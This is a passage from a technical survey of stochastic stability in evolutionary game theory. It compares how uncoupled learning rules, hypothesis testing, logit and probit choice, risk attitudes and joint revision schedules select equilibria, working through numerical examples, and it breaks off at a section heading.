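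These results hold in the limit as ε goes to zero, and the running example approaches that limit slowly. Under the rule of Pradelski and Young, the ratio of time at all-1 to time at all-2 grows like a power of 1/ε. The exponent is 0.08 with the functions above, and their restrictions on F, which they don't claim are the best possible, keep it below 1/8. Making the ratio ten times larger therefore requires experiments to become at least a hundred million times rarer. Under the rule of Marden and colleagues, the exponent is 0.4, and the same increase requires experiments to become about 100,000 times rarer.

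### Testing beliefs

*Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, by Ruifan Yang and Manxi Wu, starts from beliefs instead of payoffs. Each player has a belief about how often the others choose each action, and plays a smooth best reply to it, which is logit choice with a fixed, small amount of noise. Learning proceeds in long episodes:

1. Everyone plays the game many times without changing strategy, and observes what the others do.
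2. Each player decides at random whether to test its belief against these observations.
3. A player whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random.
4. A player whose belief passes usually keeps it, but with probability ε^f(v) it explores, which means drawing a new belief anyway. Here v is the payoff the player expects, and f is an increasing function that the designer chooses.

Since ε is less than 1 and f is increasing, players who expect higher payoffs explore less. The tests also become more accurate as ε goes to zero, because the episodes get longer.

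A state is consistent if every player's belief is close to what the others are doing. In a consistent state, everyone plays almost a best reply to an almost correct belief, so the state is an approximate Nash equilibrium, possibly one in which players randomise. Allowing players to randomise avoids the main restriction on Pradelski and Young's rule, which can select an equilibrium only if the game has a pure one.

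### Why the least satisfied player decides

Without exploration or testing errors, a consistent state lasts forever, because every belief passes its test. The proof that inconsistent states don't last assumes that each player always has some wrong belief available that would also make the player behave in a way that contradicts all the other players' beliefs. If a player with a wrong belief happens to draw this one, everybody's belief is wrong, so everybody may test and fail, and their random draws may take them to any consistent state. None of these steps needs exploration, so they have resistance 0, and the recurrent classes are exactly the consistent states.

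To leave a consistent state, at least one player has to explore, which has resistance f(v) for that player. One explorer is enough, because it can draw the belief that surprises everyone, after which the players can reach any other consistent state with no further resistance. The resistance of leaving a consistent state is therefore the smallest f(v) among the players, whichever consistent state they reach next.

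Young's tree method is unusually easy to apply here because the resistance of an arrow depends only on where it starts. All trees with the same root therefore have the same total resistance, which is the sum of the resistances of leaving every other state. This total is smallest when the root is the state with the highest resistance to leaving. Learning selects the equilibrium in which the lowest f(v) among the players is as high as possible. If f is the same for everyone, this is the max-min equilibrium, in which the worst-off player does best.

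In the running example with f(v) = v, the costs of leaving are about 8 at all-1, 6 at all-2 and 4.8 at the mixed equilibrium. (There may be several consistent states near each equilibrium, but we can treat them as one.)

| Root | Total resistance of the tree |
|---|---|
| All-1 | 6 + 4.8 = 10.8 |
| All-2 | 8 + 4.8 = 12.8 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 8 + 6 = 14 |

Learning selects all-1 here, the opposite of the result with uniform mistakes. One exploration is enough to leave either equilibrium, so selection depends only on payoff levels and not on basins of attraction. It isn't enough that players explore less when they earn more, since such players can still end up at all-2, as in the previous section.

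The selected equilibrium can therefore change even when every player's best replies stay the same. For example, if we add 3 to both payoffs against an opponent who plays 2, the payoff at all-2 rises to 9 and the rule selects all-2.

The max-min criterion also differs from maximizing total payoff when players disagree about which equilibrium is best. The marriage game and the three-contract game from earlier sections show this if one player on each side uses the rules.

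| Selection criterion | Running example | Marriage game | Three contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mistakes | All-2 | Joint ownership | Middle contract |
| Highest total payoff | All-1 | All three tie | Best for employers |
| Max-min | All-1 | Joint ownership | Middle contract |

The employers' favourite contract has the highest total, 65, but it pays the worker only 5. The middle contract pays the worse-off side 12.

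### Choosing the exploration function

Players can also have different exploration functions. Yang and Wu give an example in which two people choose between opera and football. They get nothing if they choose differently. If both choose opera, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1, and if both choose football, the payoffs are reversed. With f(v) = v for both players, both outcomes are stochastically stable because the lowest payoff at each is 1. If the second player instead uses f(v) = v − 0.1, and therefore explores slightly more, the lowest value of f is 0.9 at opera and still 1 at football. Opera is then easier to leave, so the rule selects football, the second player's favourite.

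More generally, if one player's f(v) is lower than everyone else's at every equilibrium, the rule selects the equilibrium that is best for that player. Exploring more often therefore helps a player, as it does when departures are deliberate but not when mistakes are uniform.

A designer can use this to favour a particular player, but players who choose their own functions can also use it to favour themselves. If the first player responds with f(v) = v − 0.2, leaving opera still has a resistance of 0.9 but leaving football has a resistance of only 0.8, so the rule selects opera. Each player has a reason to explore a little more than the other, and if both keep doing so, they spend less time in any equilibrium.

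### Markov games and collusion

Wang and Wu extend the max-min result to Markov games, in which players' actions affect both their current payoffs and the situation they face next. Players hold a belief about the others for each situation. Their value v is now the sum of their present and future payoffs, with a payoff t periods away multiplied by δ^t. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is closer to 1 for more patient players.

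The players don't have to see each other's actions. They can test their beliefs using noisy signals, as long as different behaviour by the others produces detectably different signals. Every situation must also be reachable from every other, so that players can collect evidence about all of them. The episodes must be long enough that a wrong test result is rarer than all the players exploring at once. The rest of the argument is the same, and the rule selects the consistent states where the lowest f(v) is highest.

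A repeated game can be treated as a Markov game whose situation is the last L public signals. Players who recall L + 1 signals can do everything that players who recall L can, by ignoring the oldest signal. Every consistent state for recall L therefore has a counterpart for recall L + 1, so longer recall can't reduce the lowest f(v) that the rule selects.

Wang and Wu apply this to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs, choose whole-number outputs from 0 to 6, and sell at a price of 12 minus total output. If they play once, one equilibrium is for each to produce 4 and earn 16. If each produced 3, both would earn 18, but then either could earn 20 by producing 4 or 5.

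When the game repeats, the firms can sustain the lower output by threatening to punish deviations. Each produces 3 until one deviates, then both produce 4 for two periods before returning to 3. A firm that deviates gains 2 once and loses 2 in each of the next two periods, so deviating is unprofitable if δ is above about 0.62. Producing 4 in every period is still an equilibrium. But the max-min rule selects whichever equilibrium gives the worst-off firm the most, so it rules out an equilibrium with profits of 16 when there is one with profits near 18.

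The theorem covers any number of firms, which may have different costs. It assumes that the one-shot game has a strict equilibrium and that some other combination of outputs gives every firm more profit. The firms must also be patient enough, remember enough signals and observe each other's outputs accurately enough. Then learning parameters exist for which, in every stochastically stable state, every firm earns more than the lowest-earning firm does in the one-shot equilibrium. If the firms are identical, each can earn close to the maximum possible when all produce the same output, which in the example is the monopoly level of 18 each. Wang and Wu describe collusion as inevitable under these conditions, although no firm is trying to maximise joint profit.

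The word "inevitable" is right only for this rule with suitable settings. All the firms have to use the same increasing exploration function and keep their strategies fixed during episodes that begin and end together. They also have to restart the market repeatedly. To test their beliefs, they need many observations of the opening periods, when they have few past signals to look at, and a continuous run includes those periods only once. Competing firms would find it hard to arrange all this without an explicit agreement.

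Computation also grows quickly with recall. In the example, even without noise, a signal is one of 49 pairs of outputs. A firm that remembers two signals needs a belief for each of 2,451 possible histories, and a firm that remembers three needs 120,100 beliefs. Wang and Wu acknowledge the problems of coordination and scale, and that players need a model of the game. They cite simulations in which Q-learning, a simpler trial-and-error algorithm, sustains collusion, but their theorem doesn't apply to Q-learning.

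### What the rules ask of players

The rules that use moods require much less of a player. It remembers an action, a payoff and a mood, and needn't know that it is playing a game. But the rule of Marden and colleagues treats any change in payoff as a sign that something is wrong. They assume constant wind. If the wind varied between periods, a turbine's output would keep departing from its benchmark, and the turbines would almost always be discontent.

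Payoffs also have to be measured on a common scale. Log-linear learning and best replies only compare a player's own payoffs with each other, but a rule that maximises the total adds up payoffs across players. Pradelski and Young point out that scaling up one player's payoffs shifts the outcome in that player's favour. This is harmless in a wind farm, where power is measured in the same units for every turbine, but harder to justify when the players are people.

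Pradelski and Young aim to show that a simple rule can work if an engineer builds it into every player. They don't claim that the rule describes how people behave. They mention that bees search nearby flowers while the nectar is good and fly further away when it isn't, and they wouldn't be surprised if people did something similar, but they know of no test of this.

### Players who don't follow the rule

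The guarantee fails if even one player departs from the rule. Shah and Marden (2026) study this case for the rule of Marden and colleagues in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*. If the departing player acts at random, perhaps because a machine is faulty, the others never settle, and every outcome occurs equally often in the long run.

A selfish player can do better by departing from the rule. Suppose two players get 0.5 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0.8 and the other gets nothing. If both follow the rule, they cooperate. Suppose instead that one player accepts a payoff u with probability ε^(1−u) while the other uses ε^((1−u)/2). The first player is pickier, and its payoff counts twice as much in the sum that the rule maximises. Mutual cooperation scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, but the outcome in which only the pickier player defects scores 0 + 2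 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the players end up at that outcome.

Shah and Marden prove that every completely uncoupled rule that maximises the total payoff has this weakness in some game. In the same game, suppose one player follows the rule but replaces its payoffs of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9. The other player can't detect this, because everything it sees would be the same if those were the real payoffs. The rule therefore maximises the false total, which is 0.9 when only the dishonest player defects and at most 0.8 otherwise. The dishonest player's real payoff is then 0.8 instead of 0.5. Shah and Marden suggest that a robust rule may need players to communicate or coordinate.

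None of this is a problem in the running example, because all-1 gives both players the highest payoff in the game. It is also less of a problem if one owner programs all the machines, although a faulty machine can still do damage. But if the players' owners have conflicting interests, each has a reason to change the rule. The collusion theorem assumes that competing firms all use the same exploration function, but a firm that prefers a different equilibrium could gain by exploring more than its rivals.

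## When the two methods select the same equilibrium

Counting mistakes and log-linear learning both select all-2 in the running example, although they assume different kinds of mistakes. When there are two strategies and one player revises at a time, both methods use the same calculation, with a different potential function for each choice rule. The common choice rules select the same equilibrium in every symmetric coordination game where players meet random opponents, but they can select different ones when payoffs depend on the rest of the population in other ways.

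### A potential for every choice rule

In *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, Sandholm (2010) describes a choice rule by a function c(d), the resistance of a mistake that loses a payoff of d. As the noise level η approaches zero, the probability of this mistake shrinks like exp(−c(d)/η).

| Choice rule | How a player errs | Resistance c(d) |
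|---|---|---|
| Uniform mistakes | With probability ε = exp(−1/η), whatever the loss | 1 |
| Logit choice | With probability 1/(1 + exp(d/η)) | d |
| Probit choice | By misjudging each payoff, with normally distributed errors of variance η | d²/4 |

Under probit choice, a player errs when the difference between the two misjudgements exceeds the loss d. This difference has variance 2η, so the probability of a mistake shrinks like exp(−d²/(4η)). Doubling the loss doubles the resistance of a mistake under logit choice and quadruples it under probit choice. Sandholm's results cover any rule in which improvements have no resistance, mistakes have positive resistance, and larger losses never have less resistance than smaller ones.

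Let x be the share of players using strategy 2, and F(x) the payoff advantage of strategy 2 over strategy 1. In the running example, F(x) = 10x − 4. Only one player revises at a time, so the possible values of x form a line and the population can move only to a neighbouring state. In the long run, it must move up between two neighbouring states as often as it moves down, or it would drift off in one direction. Detailed balance therefore holds whether or not the game has an exact potential, because it can fail only if there are cycles and a line has no cycles.

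Suppose strategy 2 is ahead by d at some point on the line. A player on strategy 1 who revises will almost certainly switch to strategy 2, the best reply, and move the population up. Moving back down takes a mistake, which has probability of about exp(−c(d)/η). The moves balance only if the population spends about exp(c(d)/η) times as long in the upper state as in the lower one. Where strategy 2 is behind by d, the ratio is about exp(−c(d)/η).

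Multiplying these ratios step by step from all-1 adds up their exponents. With N players there are Nx steps between all-1 and x, so the sum is approximately N/η times

I(x) = integral from 0 to x of ±c(|F(y)|) dy,

with a plus sign where strategy 2 is ahead and a minus sign where it is behind. The share of time at x is then roughly exp(N(I(x) − M)/η), where M is the highest value of I. The number of players available to make each move also affects the ratios, but it doesn't depend on η, so it stops mattering as the noise vanishes. Sandholm proves that this description is exact in the limit of low noise and large populations, whichever limit comes first.

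I(x) rises whenever a player switches to the better strategy, so it is an ordinal potential. Under logit choice, I is the integral of the payoff advantage, which is the game's exact potential divided by the number of players. Under uniform mistakes, the slope of I is always 1 or −1, so I measures the number of mistakes as a share of the population. Learning selects the state where I is highest. In a coordination game, this is all-2 if I(1) is positive and all-1 if I(1) is negative.

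### Width and depth

In the running example, I falls from x = 0 to the threshold at 0.4 and then rises until x = 1.

| Choice rule | Fall in the basin of all-1 | Rise in the basin of all-2 | I(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mistakes | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Logit choice | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Probit choice | 0.53 | 1.8 | 1.27 |

Multiplying the totals for uniform mistakes and logit choice by ten, the number of players, gives the exponents 2 and 10 found in earlier sections. For probit choice, the integral gives 12.7, which only approximates the 14.0 from adding up the ten steps because there are so few players. The totals can't be compared between rules because η measures something different in each, but all are positive, so all three rules select all-2.

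Under uniform mistakes, how hard a basin is to leave depends only on its width, the share of players who have to err, while under logit and probit choice it also depends on its depth, how much each of those players loses. The basin of all-2 is 1.5 times as wide as the basin of all-1, and players in it lose 1.5 times as much on average by erring. It is therefore 1.5² = 2.25 times as hard to leave under logit choice and 1.5³ = 3.375 times as hard under probit choice, which squares the losses. In this game, depth adds to the advantage that all-2 already has from its width.

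### Why the rules agree when opponents are random

When players meet random opponents, F is a straight line, because each additional player on strategy 2 changes the average payoffs by the same amount. Suppose F runs from −A at all-1 to B at all-2. In *How Noise Matters*, Blume (1994) describes a rule by the function g, where g(a)/η is the log-odds of choosing strategy 2 when its payoff is higher by a. Because F is linear, I(1) is the average of g over the range from −A to B.

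Blume calls a rule skew-symmetric if g(−a) = −g(a), which means that only the payoff difference matters and not which strategy is which. If B is greater than A, the part of the average from −A to A cancels out under such a rule and only the positive part from A to B remains, so learning selects all-2. If A is greater, it selects all-1. In either case, a large enough population ends up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the running example, only the part from 4 to 6 remains, so the average of g over the whole range is 2/10 = 0.2 for uniform mistakes and (6² − 4²)/(2 × 10) = 1 for logit choice, as in the table.

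Blume also proved the converse, that for any rule that isn't skew-symmetric there is a coordination game in which it selects the risk-dominated equilibrium. Suppose players use logit choice, except that the resistance of wrongly choosing strategy 2 is 10 percent higher than that of wrongly choosing strategy 1 when the payoff loss is the same. In the running example this lowers I(1) only from 1 to 0.92, and the resistance would have to be more than 2.25 times as high to reverse the result. But if a player loses 5 by leaving all-1 and 5.1 by leaving all-2, the basin of all-2 is only slightly larger than that of all-1, and the extra 10 percent is enough to make learning select all-1.

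Bergin and Lipman's state-dependent mistake rates also depart from skew-symmetry. If a mistake has resistance c in the basin of all-1 and 1 in the basin of all-2, then I(1) = 0.6 − 0.4c. This is negative when c is greater than 3/2, the threshold their argument gives for a large population. The disagreement about mistake rates therefore narrows to whether people are more reluctant to make one of two mistakes that lose the same payoff. Blume shows that the selected equilibrium doesn't change if players using one strategy reconsider several times as often as players using the other, because this changes the rates only by a constant factor.

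Such an asymmetry could arise if people misjudge one strategy more than the other. In an example of Blume's, players know the payoff of one strategy exactly but misjudge the other's, with errors that average zero. In the running example, suppose that large overestimates of strategy 2's payoff have probability ε^n and large underestimates have probability ε. Only overestimates upset all-1, so all-1 becomes stochastically stable when n is greater than 3/2. Blume shows that this can't happen if the errors for both strategies have the same distribution.

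In *Adaptive Play by Idiosyncratic Agents* (Myatt and Wallace, 2002), players make no mistakes, but their payoffs differ slightly, varying normally around the average. From time to time a new player replaces an old one and chooses the best reply given their own payoffs. A player who goes against the majority is therefore choosing sensibly given unusual tastes. Myatt and Wallace define the volume of a basin as the sum of its depth over all its states, and prove that the equilibrium whose basin has the largest volume is selected as the variation in payoffs shrinks.

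If tastes for the two equilibria vary equally, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium, even with only two players. But in the simpler version of the running example, where matching pays 4 on strategy 1 and 6 on strategy 2, all-1 can be selected if people differ more in how much they value matching on 2. With two players, this happens when the standard deviation of the payoff from matching on 2 is more than 1.5 times that of the payoff from matching on 1. In a large population, where width also matters, it has to be about 2.1 times as large.

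### Where the rules disagree

Payoffs can also be nonlinear. Blume's example is a network that people can join or stay out of, where the benefit of joining depends on how many others belong. Suppose the advantage of joining is 7x² − 2 when a share x have joined, so it rises from −2 when nobody has joined to 5 when everyone has. Joining is better only if more than 53 percent belong, so uniform mistakes select the state where everyone stays out. Under logit choice, I(1) = 7/3 − 2 = 1/3 is positive, so the selected state is the one where everyone joins. Staying out has the wider basin, but members would lose more by leaving a nearly full network than outsiders would lose by joining an empty one.

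Sandholm separates the three rules with a simpler game. Strategy 2 is behind by 1 until two thirds of the population use it, and after that it is ahead by k. The three totals are

- −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3 for uniform mistakes
- −2/3 + k/3 = (k − 2)/3 for logit choice
- (−2/3 + k²/3)/4 = (k² − 2)/12 for probit choice.

Uniform mistakes select all-1 for every k because its basin is twice as wide. Logit choice switches to all-2 when k exceeds 2, and probit choice does so when k exceeds √2 (about 1.41).

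| k | Uniform mistakes | Logit choice | Probit choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | all-1 | all-1 | all-1 |
| 1.7 | all-1 | all-1 | all-2 |
| 3 | all-1 | all-2 | all-2 |

Logit choice doesn't always fall between the other two. Sandholm changes the game so that strategy 2 is behind by 7 until one ninth of the population use it, and then behind by 1 as before. The larger initial deficit makes all-1 harder to leave under both logit and probit choice, but more so under probit choice because it squares the 7. Logit choice now switches to all-2 at k = 4 and probit choice at √18, or about 4.24, so between those values only logit choice selects all-2.

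In another of Sandholm's games, the three rules select three different states. Strategy 2 earns 1 less than strategy 1 when x is below 5/9, 6 more between 5/9 and 2/3, 3 less between 2/3 and 8/9, and 5 more above 8/9. This isn't a coordination game, since learning without mistakes can also settle at x = 2/3, where both strategies are in use. The table shows the potential at each of the three states where learning can settle.

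| Choice rule | All-1 | Two thirds on strategy 2 | All-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mistakes | **0** | −0.44 | −0.56 |
| Logit choice | 0 | **0.11** | 0 |
| Probit choice | 0 | 0.86 | **1.06** |

### The exact condition for agreement

An analyst who doesn't know which rule people follow would like to know when it doesn't matter. Sandholm's answer, for coordination games, is a stricter version of risk dominance. A strategy is stochastically dominant if, for every a ≥ 0, it is ahead by more than a over at least as large a share of the line as the other strategy is. All-2 is then stochastically stable under every rule that Sandholm allows if and only if strategy 2 is stochastically dominant, and the same holds for all-1 and strategy 1. (If two states tie for the highest potential, this counts both as stable.)

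To see why, take a rule in which a mistake has a fixed resistance if it loses more than a, and almost none otherwise. The difference in potential between all-2 and all-1 is then proportional to the share of states where strategy 2 is ahead by more than a, minus the share where strategy 1 is ahead by more than a. Any resistance that never falls as the loss grows can be built by adding up such steps. So if strategy 2's share is at least as large as strategy 1's for every a, all-2 has at least as high a potential as all-1. But if strategy 2's share is smaller at some level b, a rule with a very high resistance for losses above b will select all-1.

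In the running example, strategy 2 is ahead by more than a over a share 0.6 − a/10 of the line, and strategy 1 is ahead by more than a over a share 0.4 − a/10, as long as these shares are positive. For instance, strategy 2 is ahead by more than 2 over 40 percent of the line, and strategy 1 over 20 percent. Strategy 2 is therefore stochastically dominant. The risk-dominant strategy is stochastically dominant whenever F is a straight line, so the two conditions are equivalent with random opponents.

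In the game with parameter k, strategy 1 is stochastically dominant only if k is at most 1. When k is 1.2, uniform mistakes, logit choice and probit choice all select all-1, but a rule with resistance d⁴ selects all-2, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07, which is greater than 2. So agreement among the three standard rules doesn't guarantee that other rules select the same equilibrium.

Blume had found an equivalent condition in 1994 for games in which a strategy's advantage grows as more people use it. In the network example, if the loss from joining an empty network stays at 2, every rule selects staying out when the gain from joining a full network is at most 2, and joining when the gain is more than 6. For gains in between, the outcome depends on the rule.

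Sandholm's condition covers only rules in which the resistance of a mistake depends on the loss and not on which strategy the player is leaving. It does not cover Bergin and Lipman's state-dependent mistake rates or the deliberate departures of Naidu and colleagues.

### Populations that mix rules

People in a real population may follow different choice rules. Newton (2019), in *Conventions under Heterogeneous Choice Rules*, shows that it is enough to check Pęski's condition for each player separately. This condition requires switches to strategy 1 to be no more likely than the corresponding switches to strategy 2.

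If a player sometimes follows one rule and sometimes another, the resistance of a switch is the smaller of its resistances under the two rules, because the more likely route determines how fast a mistake's probability shrinks. Suppose both rules meet Pęski's condition, so that under each of them a certain switch to strategy 1 has at least as much resistance as the corresponding switch to strategy 2. The same then holds for the smaller resistances, so the mixture also meets the condition. This argument also works when different players follow different rules. Newton also proves that it doesn't matter whether players revise together or separately, provided they choose independently.

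On any network, the result applies to anyone for whom strategy 2 is risk-dominant and whose chance of making a mistake depends only on their own loss from it and never rises with that loss. Uniform mistakes, logit choice and probit choice all meet the condition on mistakes.

Suppose five of the ten players in the running example make uniform mistakes with probability exp(−1/η), and the other five use logit choice at noise level η. The easiest way out of all-1 takes four mistakes, with losses of 4, 2.89, 1.78 and 0.67 in turn. The first three are easiest for players who make uniform mistakes, with a resistance of 1 each, and the last is easiest for a logit player, with a resistance of 0.67, for a total of 3.67. Leaving all-2 takes five uniform mistakes and then a logit mistake that loses 0.44, for a total of 5.44. All-2 is harder to leave, so it is still selected.

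The selected equilibrium can change if players care about one another. Suppose each player gives other people's payoffs a weight w relative to their own. Switching from strategy 1 to strategy 2 lowers the payoff of an opponent on strategy 1 by 8 and raises the payoff of an opponent on strategy 2 by 2. The advantage of strategy 2 becomes 10x − 4 + w(10x − 8), and the threshold rises from 0.4 to (4 + 8w)/(10 + 10w). If w is greater than 1/3, the threshold is above one half and players end up at all-1, which is better for everybody.

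Newton also covers imitators, who copy strategies with higher payoffs. For them, the theorem requires one strategy to have at least as high a payoff as the other both when players match and when they don't. In the running example, strategy 1 has the higher payoff for a match (8 against 6) and strategy 2 has the higher payoff for a mismatch (4 against 0), so Newton's theorem doesn't apply.

The theorem doesn't settle games in which the two sides favour different equilibria, either. Ille finds in *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions* that making mistakes rarer when they reduce payoffs more doesn't change the prediction in symmetric two-strategy games, but may change it in asymmetric ones. In Van Damme and Weibull's game with samples of 21 plays, for example, either of two kinds of mistake can upset each convention.

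| Convention | Mistakes by row players | Mistakes by column players |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7, each losing 5 | 15, each losing 1 |
| B | 14, each losing 2 | 6, each losing 2 |

With uniform mistakes, the resistances are 7 for leaving A and 6 for leaving B, so adaptive play selects A. With logit choice, where the resistance of each mistake equals the loss d, the resistances are 15 and 12, and adaptive play again selects A. With probit choice, where the resistance of each mistake is d²/4, they are 3.75 and 6, so adaptive play selects B.

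### Attitudes to risk

So far, players have compared average payoffs. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, by Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, replaces the average with

(1/β) × ln(average of exp(β × payoff)).

A player with positive β gives extra weight to high payoffs and so seeks risk, while a player with negative β avoids it. As β approaches zero, the formula approaches the ordinary average.

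In the running example, if an opponent is equally likely to play either strategy, strategy 1 yields 8 or 0 and strategy 2 yields 4 or 6. A player who doesn't care about risk values these at 4 and 5. At β = 0.14, the player values both at about 5.07, because this way of averaging adds more value when the payoffs are further apart. This β is the critical value for uniform mistakes, and above it all-1 has the wider basin.

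Under logit choice, the critical value is about 0.21. Mohammadi and colleagues note that it may differ between the rules. It does here because the risk-adjusted advantage is no longer a straight line in x. When β is 0.18, strategy 1 is the better choice if more than 47 percent of opponents use it, so uniform mistakes select all-1. But players still lose more from mistakes in the basin of all-2, so logit choice selects all-2. So the choice rule can matter even with random opponents if players aren't risk-neutral.

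Both rules select the same equilibrium at every β if its strategy has both the higher payoff for matching and the better worst case. Mohammadi and colleagues extend this to two populations with different attitudes to risk. When no such equilibrium exists, they can still calculate the result for two populations under uniform mistakes, but the general case under logit choice remains open.

A population whose members have different attitudes to risk may not coordinate. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) shows that a split state, in which each of two groups uses a different strategy, can be an equilibrium. Suppose half of a hundred players in the running example have β = 0.5 and the other half have β = −0.5. The risk-seekers prefer strategy 1 if more than 29 percent of the others use it, and the risk-avoiders only if more than 89 percent do. When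 the risk-seekers all play 1 and the risk-avoiders all play 2, nobody wants to switch. The average payoffs are about 4 and 5, which is worse for everyone than either all-1 or all-2.

With uniform mistakes, the population spends most of its time at all-2 rather than at this split state. Going from the split state to all-2 takes 21 mistakes, and going back takes 29. Going from all-1 to the split state takes 11. The stochastic potential is therefore 21 + 11 = 32 for all-2 and 29 + 11 = 40 for the split state. It is higher still for all-1, because reaching it from either of the other states takes 39 mistakes.

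## Games without a potential, and players who revise together

The previous section's comparisons mostly involved two strategies and one player revising at a time, and the formula for log-linear learning also requires an exact potential. The tree method requires none of these assumptions, so we can use it to see what happens without them.

### Logit choice in any game

Alós-Ferrer and Netzer extended the tree method to logit choice in any finite game and under any revision schedule, meaning any rule for which players get to revise in the same period. They measure each move by its waste, summed over everyone who revises, including players who keep their old strategy when another would be better. Each player's waste is the payoff of the best reply minus the payoff of the strategy the player picks, both against what the others were doing before the move. Under logit choice with noise level τ,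 a move's waste is its resistance, so the stochastically stable outcomes are the roots of the trees with the smallest total waste.

When a game has an exact potential and only one player revises at a time, this gives the outcome with the highest potential, but other games can behave differently. In the following game, both players always receive the same payoff.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
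|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 10 | 8 |
| Row plays B | 0 | 9 |

If both play A, the column player can switch to B at a waste of 2, and the row player then gains by following. If both play B, the row player can switch to A at a waste of 1, and the column player gains by following. Leaving A wastes more than leaving B, so learning selects A. Now triple the row player's payoffs. No best reply changes, and each player's gains are still a fixed multiple of the change in the same potential. But leaving B now wastes 3 while leaving A still wastes 2, so learning selects B, even though the potential is 9 there and 10 at A.

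With only a generalised ordinal potential, logit choice may not even settle at an equilibrium.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Row plays B | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

Every sequence of improvements ends at the only pure equilibrium, where the row player plays A and the column player plays B. But the column player is indifferent there, and under logit choice picks A half the time. The row player then moves to B, the column player moves to B, and the row player returns to A. Every move in this cycle is a best response, so all four outcomes are stochastically stable. As the noise vanishes, the players spend half their time at the equilibrium and a sixth at each of the other outcomes.

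### Several players revising at once

Joint revision can change the selected outcome even in a game with an exact potential. Suppose three players each choose A or B and all receive the same payoff, so the shared payoff function is also the potential.

| Players on B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each player | 10 | 7 | 0 | 9 |

The two strict equilibria are all-A and all-B. If players revise one at a time, leaving all-A wastes 3 for the first player to switch and 7 for the second, a total of 10, after which the third gains by switching too. Leaving all-B wastes 9 in total, so learning selects all-A.

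Now suppose that all three players occasionally revise in the same period. At all-A, two of them can then pick B at the same time. Each loses only 3, because each compares payoffs as if the others were staying on A. The total waste is 6, since the third player can join them with no further waste. Leaving all-B still requires a waste of 9, so learning selects all-B. *General Revision Protocols in Best Response Algorithms for Potential Games* (Bosshard, 2016) describes a three-player example by Pierre Coucheney and colleagues with the same totals of 6 and 9.

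Like other constant factors, the frequency of joint revisions doesn't affect the limit, but it matters a great deal at a given noise level. If all three players revise together with a small probability ρ in each period, the ratio of time at all-B to time at all-A is about 1.5ρ × exp(3/τ) when the noise level τ is low. If ρ is one in a million, play spends more time at all-B than at all-A only when τ is below about 0.22.

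The running example doesn't have this problem. *Robust stochastic stability* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2015) shows that logit choice selects the outcome with the highest potential under every revision schedule in symmetric two-strategy games that are supermodular, meaning that a strategy's advantage grows with the number of others using it. The running example meets this condition because each additional player on strategy 2 makes it more attractive. The three-player game doesn't, because a player who switches from A to B loses 3 if nobody else is on B but 7 if one other player is.

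Alós-Ferrer and Netzer also find that a weaker condition is enough when mistakes are uniform. In the three-player game, uniform mistakes select all-A whether or not the players sometimes revise together, because leaving all-A takes at least two mistakes and leaving all-B takes one. Logit choice is more sensitive to timing here because it depends on the size of each loss, which depends on what the others were doing when the player decided.

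### Always revising together

Bosshard reports that in two-player games where best replies are always unique, occasional joint revision can't displace the outcome with the highest exact potential. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2012) studies the extreme case in which every player revises in every period.

If two players do this in the running example, each player's choice depends only on the other's choice in the previous period. Play therefore splits into two chains of replies, one starting with each player's first choice. With the mistake probabilities for noise 1 given earlier (1.8 and 0.25 percent), each chain spends 87.9 percent of its time on strategy 2. The two chains are independent in the long run, so we can multiply their shares.

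| Revision at noise 1 | All-1 | All-2 | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player at a time | 11.9% | 87.7% | 0.4% |
| Both players at once | 1.5% | 77.3% | 21.3% |

The players now fail to coordinate a fifth of the time, but the average share of players on strategy 2 is 87.9 percent under both schedules. Auletta and colleagues prove that the two averages are equal whenever the players form two groups and play exact potential games only against members of the other group. On other networks, the distance from this structure limits the gap between the averages.

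As the noise falls, the players in the running example still spend nearly all their time at all-2. But if a player loses the same amount by leaving either equilibrium, Auletta and colleagues find that each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time at every noise level. Under log-linear learning, the players would spend almost all their time at the two equilibria when the noise is low.

### Rules that tolerate more

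Engineers who use log-linear learning to control machines often can't make them take turns revising. Marden and Shamma designed slight variants of the rule that still select the outcomes with the highest potential when players revise together. In one variant, each player revises independently, with a probability that falls as the noise does. In the three-player game, joint revisions change which outcome is selected because exp(3/τ) grows without limit while ρ stays fixed. If each player revises with probability exp(−m/τ), two players revise together about exp(−m/τ) times as often as one revises alone, so All-A is selected again when m is greater than 3. But players then rarely revise.

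Machines may also be able to switch only to certain actions from their current one. Suppose two robots receive the same payoff, and the column robot can move only to a neighbouring column.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Down | 10 | −10 | −10 |

The potential is highest at (down, left). If the column robot could move directly from right to left, leaving (up, right) would waste 9 and leaving (down, left) would waste 10. With the restriction, the column robot must first move from right to middle, which wastes 9. At its next revision it can return to right and earn 9, so continuing to left wastes another 9. Leaving (up, right) now wastes 18, and learning selects (up, right).

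Marden and Shamma's binary log-linear learning avoids this. A player who revises picks one permitted alternative at random and makes a logit choice between that action and its current one. The column robot in the middle then sometimes compares only middle and left, which give it the same payoff, so moving left wastes nothing. Leaving up and right wastes 9 again. *From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives Marden and Shamma's general result that binary log-linear learning selects exactly the outcomes with the highest potential, provided that players can reach every action by permitted moves and can reverse each move.

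### When learning still reaches an equilibrium

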